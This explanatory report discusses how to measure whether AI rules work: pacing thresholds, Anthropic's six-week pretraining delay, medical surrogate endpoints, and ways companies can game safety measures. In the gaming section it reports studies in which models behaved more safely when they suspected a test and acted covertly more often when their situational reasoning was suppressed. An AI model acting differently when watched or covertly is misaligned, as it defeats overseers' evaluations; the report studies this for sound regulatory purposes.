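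Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research of a model that makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They derived it from the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's refers to double the usual pace over a year. If "several months" means three, both give twelve months' worth of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 and (2 − 1) × 12 = 12.

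The rate is the rise in a company's best ECI score divided by the time between the two releases. Anthropic's best score rose from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 357 days, a trend of about 16.4 points a year. It later rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Claude Mythos Preview in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the trend, well below the threshold of five times, which Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross.

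Officials have to calculate the trend from a fixed period. If they kept updating it, steady acceleration would also raise the baseline, and they might never see a break from it even after progress had become several times faster.

The threshold would be a very loose speed limit. Anterola and colleagues designed it as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, and progress at four times the trend would not trigger it. It is also backward-looking, because a new model's score reflects how much earlier models helped to build it. A company can also lower its measured rate by waiting. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 134 days, the rate would have halved without any change in what its researchers had achieved. Testers would therefore need access to models inside the companies.

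A speed limit on capability gives developers a reason to prefer low scores, as do duties tied to high scores. Lifland and colleagues suggest including private tests that are harder to game, but testers would also have to make sure they had the strongest version of the company's model.

If companies kept stockpiling computing power while a rule slowed capability, capability might rise steeply once the rule ended. *The scramble*, a list of open questions about pacing, includes whether they would do so. A fair evaluation would measure growth while the rule was in force and also when models reached a given level, even if that happened after the rule had lapsed.

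### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small test case when it postponed pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

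Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. The company delayed one training run and continued its other research.

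The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before new models help with AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

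Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as an initial legal requirement. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks, and the 60-to-90-day wait to postpone it by about 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are longer than the waits themselves because a wait recurs with each new model, whereas the delay to pretraining happens once. The estimates come from one group's models and are very uncertain. The waits would also have to stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress to have this effect.

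annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a legal wait could work. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period was over. Training could continue meanwhile. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up unused until training resumed.

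The six-week delay does very little to slow AI. But Anthropic's stated purpose was better security and alignment, so it would be fairer to ask whether the weights would be harder to steal in January than in November. If so, the delay could be worthwhile even with no effect on capability.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Audited disclosures of computing power would help answer this. Chips moved from pretraining to another kind of capability training would still count as capability research, so a real slowdown would reduce the total computing power used for that research.

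### Those who want a halt and those who reject slowing

Some people think pacing is far too modest. Westover wants immediate American limits as a stopgap, followed by an international ban on AI until researchers know how to build powerful systems safely. Westover points to a plan for such a ban by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The ban might have to last for decades, and inspectors would have to find and monitor the world's existing AI chips. Lifland also thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

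Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Leicht warns that a country that stops might later have to resume from a worse position. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's premise that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Yet Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems other than the economic and social ones, which implies that the case for slowing down depends mainly on the risks of future models.

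Other people object to slowing progress at all, or would do it only under strict conditions. The most concrete harm from slowing down is lost benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP, an American think tank, would therefore make pacing conditional. Governments would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. They would encourage a company to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing models, only if it crossed one of those thresholds.

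There are several answers to the objection about China, all uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer methods to steal. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on distillation, which is disputed. Cooperation may also be hard to get, since TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

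Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the companies may be sincere but points out that a slower pace would also help them strategically. Their motives do not determine whether a slowdown reduces risk, but they are a good reason to have outsiders design and check it.

### Whether pacing competes with other measures

Pacing and safety requirements are separate choices. Leicht notes that someone could want strict safety standards without slower progress, or oppose such standards but want slower progress so that defenders have time to react. In practice, the two can compete for money, staff and political attention.

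*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model in which a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator decides where extra power for safety research should come from. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking that power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

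In that model, nearly all the benefit comes from more safety research and hardly any from slowing down. This challenges the AI Futures Project's second option, which would give customers a larger share. But the 75% and 25% figures are assumptions, and the regulator in the model has to respect a deadline for every capability, so the result is weak evidence about a halt lasting many years.

For misuse, the value of slowing capability depends on whether defenders use the extra time and whether other developers slow down too. In the earlier example, a capability becomes freely available in month 9 and defences are finished in month 15, which leaves six months of exposure. A rule that delays both the capability's first appearance and its free release by three months moves the free release to month 12. If defenders still start only when the capability appears, they finish in month 18 and the exposure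 is still six months. If they use the extra time and finish in month 15, the exposure falls to three months. But if the rule slows only the leading companies and someone else releases an equivalent in month 9, defenders who waited for the leading companies finish in month 18 and the exposure grows to nine months.

A slower pace also spreads out defenders' work. If new dangerous capabilities appeared half as often, defenders would be working on about two at once instead of nearly four.

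## What to do when the measures disagree

A regulator who tracks several measures of AI safety will sometimes see one improve while another gets worse. For example, companies' safeguards might become harder to get past in the same year that a new open-weight model lets attackers avoid them altogether. To decide whether a rule worked that year, the regulator needs to know how far to trust each measure.

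### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug regulators face a similar problem. To find out whether a blood pressure drug prevents strokes, researchers can count strokes among thousands of patients over several years, or measure blood pressure after a few months. In the second case, blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. According to the US FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate.

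A surrogate measure can improve while patients get worse. Heart attack survivors with more than ten extra heartbeats an hour were much more likely than others to die suddenly, so there was good reason to hope that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 755 survivors took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the patients who took them were 2.5 times as likely to die. The researchers stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months.

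A measure that predicts which patients will die may not predict what a treatment will do, because the treatment may also affect the body in other ways (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, *Validated Surrogate Endpoint*, 2016).

Refusal rates could mislead an AI regulator for a related reason. Suppose attackers make less use of models that refuse dangerous requests more often. This might be because careful companies train their models to refuse and also monitor accounts, ban attackers and protect the weights. A law that made a careless company raise its refusal rate would not make it adopt these other safeguards, so misuse might hardly fall.

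The FDA treats a surrogate as validated only after extensive evidence, usually including clinical trials. No measure of catastrophic AI misuse can meet that standard, because the harm is too rare to count. But the FDA can also approve a drug based on a middle category of surrogates, those "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", and researchers then collect more data on whether patients benefit. A government could similarly adopt an AI rule because it improves safeguards, then check its effect on fraud, break-ins and other harms that are common enough to count.

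### Five tests of a measure

A good measure of whether an AI rule works would pass five tests:

1. It responds to the rule. If the rule works, the measure changes by enough for someone to notice.
2. It tracks harm. When a rule improves the measure, people suffer less harm than they otherwise would have.
3. Outsiders can measure it, so that nobody has to take a company's word for the result.
4. It is hard to game, meaning that a company can't easily improve the figure without reducing the danger.
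5. It means the same from year to year, so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the world.

None of the five measures passes them all:

| Measure | Responds to the rule | Tracks harm | Outsiders can measure it | Hard to game | Same from year to year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Rarely: most rules leave capability alone | Partly: it indicates the harm possible if safeguards fail | Yes, if they get a version without safeguards | No: weak testing lowers it | Partly: testers change tasks and token limits |
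| Residual risk | Yes: better safeguards lower it | Best in principle, since it estimates harm directly | Partly: they can attack safeguards but must guess the number of attackers | No: hopeful assumptions lower it | Poorly: assumptions and attack methods change |
| Access | Yes, for rules on vetting and security | Partly: many people with access do no harm | Mostly: they can apply under false names, but theft is hard to detect | Partly: a company can define the restricted capability narrowly | Partly: the same checks may guard a stronger model |
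| Mitigation lag | Yes, for rules that speed up protection | Partly: it leaves out how many attacks happen meanwhile | Partly: the first date is often known only inside the company | No: late testing shortens it | Yes, if the capability and the protection keep the same definitions |
| Rate of capability growth | Only for pacing rules | Weakly for misuse: slow growth can still reach a dangerous level | Partly: they can't see unreleased models | No: weak testing or a delayed release lowers it | Poorly: tests change and the normal rate is uncertain |

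The first column depends on the rule. A pacing rule should change the growth rate, and a rule on identity checks should change access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the main company frameworks and computing-power thresholds cover what developers must do as capability rises, but contain little about who may obtain it. A regulator who used those frameworks as a template might therefore forget to measure access.

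Anyone who combines results from two versions of a test without adjusting them could mistake a change in the test for faster progress. METR, for example, has revised its test of a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the results of seven models on the old and new versions. Costa estimates that a model with ten times another's horizon on the old version would have about sixteen times the other's horizon on the new one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 25.

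Testers can avoid this mistake by running old models on each new version of a test. But Costa calculates that they would need to run 23 to 31 models on both versions to detect a 10% distortion, far more than most comparisons include.

A measure can also become less informative while the test stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of the computing power used in pretraining, which regulators adopted early on to decide which models to cover. It was a reasonable guide when new abilities came mainly from bigger training runs, but it became a worse one as developers found other ways to improve models.

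### How companies could game the measures

Performance-based regulation judges companies by an outcome and lets each one choose how to achieve it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such rules work only as well as the regulator can monitor the outcome. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that apparently recognised laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits implied. The company evaded the American standards for seven years, until a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

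Regulators had a warning in 1998, when the US environmental regulator sued the leading makers of truck engines over engines that passed laboratory tests but allegedly polluted more on the road. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

An AI company can make its model look less capable than it is by not testing it very hard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. That model is long obsolete, but weak testing can still understate what a model can do.

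McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran ten models on 71 hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the limit AISI used to compare open-weight models. All ten were still improving when they reached it. A larger limit made almost no difference on medical questions. On hacking, though, a company can lower its model's score by choosing a tight limit, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it did so to save money or to stay below a threshold.

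Weak testing also shortens the reported mitigation lag, because the company notices the capability late. Suppose it finishes a model in January, doesn't test it with enough tokens to pass a hacking threshold until July, and turns on a new filter in August. The reported lag is one month, but the true lag is seven. Any duties that the threshold triggers also start six months late.

Small token limits can also distort the measured rate of growth, because newer models usually gain more from large limits, as McFadyen and colleagues found. Suppose an old model scores 40% with a small limit and 45% with a large one, while its successor scores 50% and 75%. A company that always used the small limit would report growth of 10 points, when the true figure is at least 30. Keeping the test the same from year to year doesn't solve this if the test was already weak. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing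 model generations across a wide range of token limits and publishing the whole curve of scores.

A company can make residual risk look lower by assuming that few people will attack, or by giving testers a better-protected version than some customers get. *FUSE* (2026), a study of twelve models, warns that a filter placed in front of a model can improve its safety score without reducing what the model can do. Such a filter is a real safeguard while it is running, but the company can switch it off or set it differently for different customers, so test results for one version may not apply to the others.

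A model may behave better in tests without its developer intending it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes overall.

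Experiments by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research give stronger evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation. Safeguard tests should therefore resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

Access is somewhat harder to game, but a company could still define the restricted capability as "writing a complete exploit" while its public model supplied every part of one. To catch this, an auditor would have to try assembling an exploit from those parts.

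New Zealand's government wanted emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer patients within six hours. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) describes evidence that some hospitals gamed this measure by moving patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or by stopping the clock. An AI company could similarly shorten its measured mitigation lag by announcing a filter that barely works, unless the lag ends only once the filter has withstood outside testers for a set time.

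Measurement is still useful even when people game it. Hamblin and Shuker note that targets often produce real improvement at first, with gaming added on top. To find out how much of an improvement is real, regulators can compare official results with a source that companies do not control. A study summarised by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, compared laboratory ratings of fuel consumption with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers used on the road over 12 years. The gap widened sharply after European governments began to base taxes and standards on the ratings.

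For AI, the equivalent would be to compare the safeguard failures a company finds in its own tests with those that outside testers and incident investigators find. If a gap opened after a rule took effect, that would be a sign of gaming, though attackers might also have improved.

### Safer companies and a new open-weight model

Suppose a rule halves residual risk at every regulated company, and then a developer outside the regulator's reach publishes the weights of a capable model. People make 200 attempts a year at some attack. Full help from a regulated model raises the chance of success by seven percentage points. The rule cuts the share of attempts in which safeguards fail from 10% to 5%, which reduces the added successes from 1.4 a year to 0.7. The open-weight model raises everyone's chance by five points:

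| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Added successes before the open-weight model | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Added successes after it | 10.4 | 10.2 |

Each company can truthfully report that it has halved the risk from its own product, even though the public faces about seven times as many added attacks as before the rule. The rule still prevents 0.2 successful attacks a year, but it matters much less than it did.

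As with access, the regulator has to count the danger from all models together, but it should also publish how much difference the rule makes. Blaming the companies for the total would be unfair, and repealing the rule would make things slightly worse. Any extra money would do more good spent on defences that work against every model, such as faster software repairs.

This verdict would change if the rule had helped cause the open-weight release, for example by driving a developer to a country without such rules. The regulator would then have to count the extra attacks against the rule. A developer's public plans from before the rule would be useful evidence, since a release already scheduled can't be a response to it.

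### Safeguards that companies would have added anyway

Safeguards may also improve for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as a company's fear of scandals and lawsuits. A comparison group can help show whether the rule made a difference, as it did with the National Health Service. In the early 2000s, England tied strong incentives to hospital targets. Wales, with broadly similar funding and goals, did not. By 2002, waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE's *Improving public services*. This difference is much better evidence for the English policy than the fall in England alone. But researchers also suspected English hospitals of gaming their ratings, so the comparison may overstate the real improvement.

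AI regulators will rarely have a comparison case like Wales, but they can partly make up for this by comparing companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A rule probably has the least effect on companies that would have complied anyway, so the regulator should look for its effect at those that had lagged behind.

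Suppose safeguards fail in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of attempts at four careful companies and in 30% at a fifth. After the rule takes effect, the four careful companies each improve by one percentage point, and the fifth drops to 10%. The average falls from 10% to 5.2%. If the careful companies would have improved anyway and the fifth would have done nothing, the rule accounts for five-sixths of the fall. The rule may matter even more, because attackers who try several companies will tend to find the weakest one.

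A rule can also be valuable by stopping companies from weakening their safeguards, even if nothing seems to change. For example, a law could remove OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards when a rival releases an unprotected model. A regulator who looked only for improvement would miss this benefit. To detect it, the regulator would need to record what each company was planning, or was free to do, before the law took effect.

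### Lower average harm and a larger worst case

Expected harm can fall even as the worst possible outcome gets worse. Suppose there are 100 small attacks a year that cost $1 million each, and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion. Expected harm is $100 million plus $10 million, or $110 million. A year later, better safeguards have cut the small attacks to 40, but models have become more capable and a catastrophe would now cost $50 billion. If the chance of a catastrophe is still 0.1%, expected harm is $40 million plus $50 million, or $90 million.

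Expected harm fell by 18%, but that result depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If the chance of a catastrophe was above 0.15% in both years, expected harm rose instead. No current forecasting method can distinguish 0.1% from 0.15%, so the fall in expected harm is weak evidence of progress. The fivefold increase in the possible loss is also an estimate, but it doesn't depend on that probability.

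The regulator could set a separate limit for extreme losses, so that a reduction in small crimes can't make up for a greater danger of catastrophe. The limit could apply to the loss that has a stated chance, say one in a thousand, of occurring in a year. In the example, that loss rises from $10 billion to $50 billion. A limit on the worst case would be less practical, because people can always imagine something worse and the limit might block everything.

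Capability scores are most useful here, as a rough guide to the harm that could follow if all the safeguards failed at once. A country might reasonably accept a somewhat larger worst case for a kind of fraud where banks can reimburse the victims. Accepting a larger worst case for an epidemic is much harder to justify, because nobody can undo the deaths.

### Filters that also block legitimate work

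A company can reduce misuse of its model by blocking large numbers of requests, many of them harmless. Coglianese calls the general problem tunnel vision in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, and gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. American regulators at first required only that the bottles be hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left them open, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Regulators eventually required containers that adults could open but children could not.

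Filters could backfire in the same way. Suppose a strict filter prevents 30 attacks a year that would have used the model. It also slows down security staff who use the model to repair software, and attackers with other tools exploit the delay to carry out 40 more attacks. Misuse of the model falls by 30 attacks, but total attacks rise by 10. Some defenders may also switch to an open-weight model, which no company monitors for abuse.

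A standard for filters should therefore also cover how much legitimate work users can complete. Testers could give real defenders the same repair tasks with and without the filter, and record how many they finish and how long they take. This would be more informative than counting blocked requests, because a user who rephrases a question once loses much less than one who gives up.

Test results depend on who takes part. Early American air bags protected many people but killed some children and smaller adults, because the required test used only dummies the size of an average man. Similarly, a filter that works smoothly for a large bank's security team may obstruct a volunteer who maintains open-source software, or a hospital technician who describes a problem in unusual terms.

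### One headline number or a small set

The advantages of a single headline number are that ministers and voters can see whether it has improved, and a company can't excuse a bad result by pointing to a better one. A long list of indicators makes it easy for everyone to find a result that looks good.

A single combined number may hide what matters. In 2009 the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Commission, which studied how to measure economic and social progress, used the example of a car whose dashboard added the speed to the fuel left in the tank. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* quotes the passage, in which the commission says that a driver needs both figures and that their sum is useless.

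An AI safety index would have the same defect. Suppose a country gets 60 out of 100 for safeguards, 70 for access control and 80 for protection against the worst case. The next year it gets 90, 80 and 50. The average rises from 70 to 73, although protection against the worst case is much weaker. An official could make the same results look like a large success or a failure by changing the weights.

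Even a well-chosen headline measure is hard to interpret once companies know that it matters. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* points out that when reported results meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether performance is good or the organisation has gamed the figure. A second measure that is hard for companies to game in the same way can help distinguish the two.

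The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, designed a set of safety indicators for nuclear power plants and warned that any one of them might mean nothing in isolation. It did not intend plants to combine the indicators into an overall score, but some of the plants that tested them did. An AI regulator that publishes several figures should expect newspapers and politicians to combine them too.

IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), a paper on measuring social progress, argues that a single indicator and a wider set should always be used together. For AI rules, it would be sensible to use a small set of measures, with one headline measure chosen to match the rule's purpose. For a rule on safeguards, the headline could be how long skilled testers need to get past them. The regulator would report the other measures next to it without adding them into a single score.

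The regulator should also decide in advance what to do when the measures conflict. For instance, if the estimated worst case grew by more than half in a year, the regulator could refuse to call the rule successful that year until it had investigated why. Without such a commitment, officials could wait for the results and then choose the measure that made their policy look best.

### What a regulator would have to collect

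Companies hold much of the evidence and often publish too little for others to judge them. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* in 2025, developers usually did not explain why their test results showed that a model was safe, even when it had scored well on dangerous tasks. The International AI Safety Report found in early 2026 that there were still no standardised external audits. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, which may help, but only if the auditors get the right information.

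A regulator who wanted to use all five measures would need:

- Capability results for each major model without safeguards, at several token limits, along with the tools and number of attempts. Testers should also run older models on new tests.
- The time that outside testers need to get past the safeguards on each version customers can use, and the effect of those safeguards on legitimate work.
- The number of approved users, the results of applications under false names, and known cases of stolen accounts or weights.
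- The dates when each model was first able to run, when the company first tested it for a dangerous capability, when a working safeguard was in place, and when an open-weight equivalent appeared.
- Estimates of the number of attackers and the harm per attack, with the assumptions stated, and a separate estimate for extreme losses.
- A record of computing power used for capability research, if the rule aims to slow capability.

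Some of these details would help attackers, so companies can't publish everything. Bowen and colleagues recommend that the law require companies to give approved government bodies their results both with and without safeguards. The public would at least learn which thresholds a model had crossed, while officials could check the full methods.

Collecting all this would be expensive, so a regulator with a small budget should start with the evidence it can't recover later. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) holds that a measurable policy states its objective and identifies a suitable baseline. Testers can rerun an old open-weight model years later, but they can't attack a company's old filters once the company has replaced them. The regulator therefore needs to test companies' current filters, and record what the companies plan to do next, before the rule takes effect.
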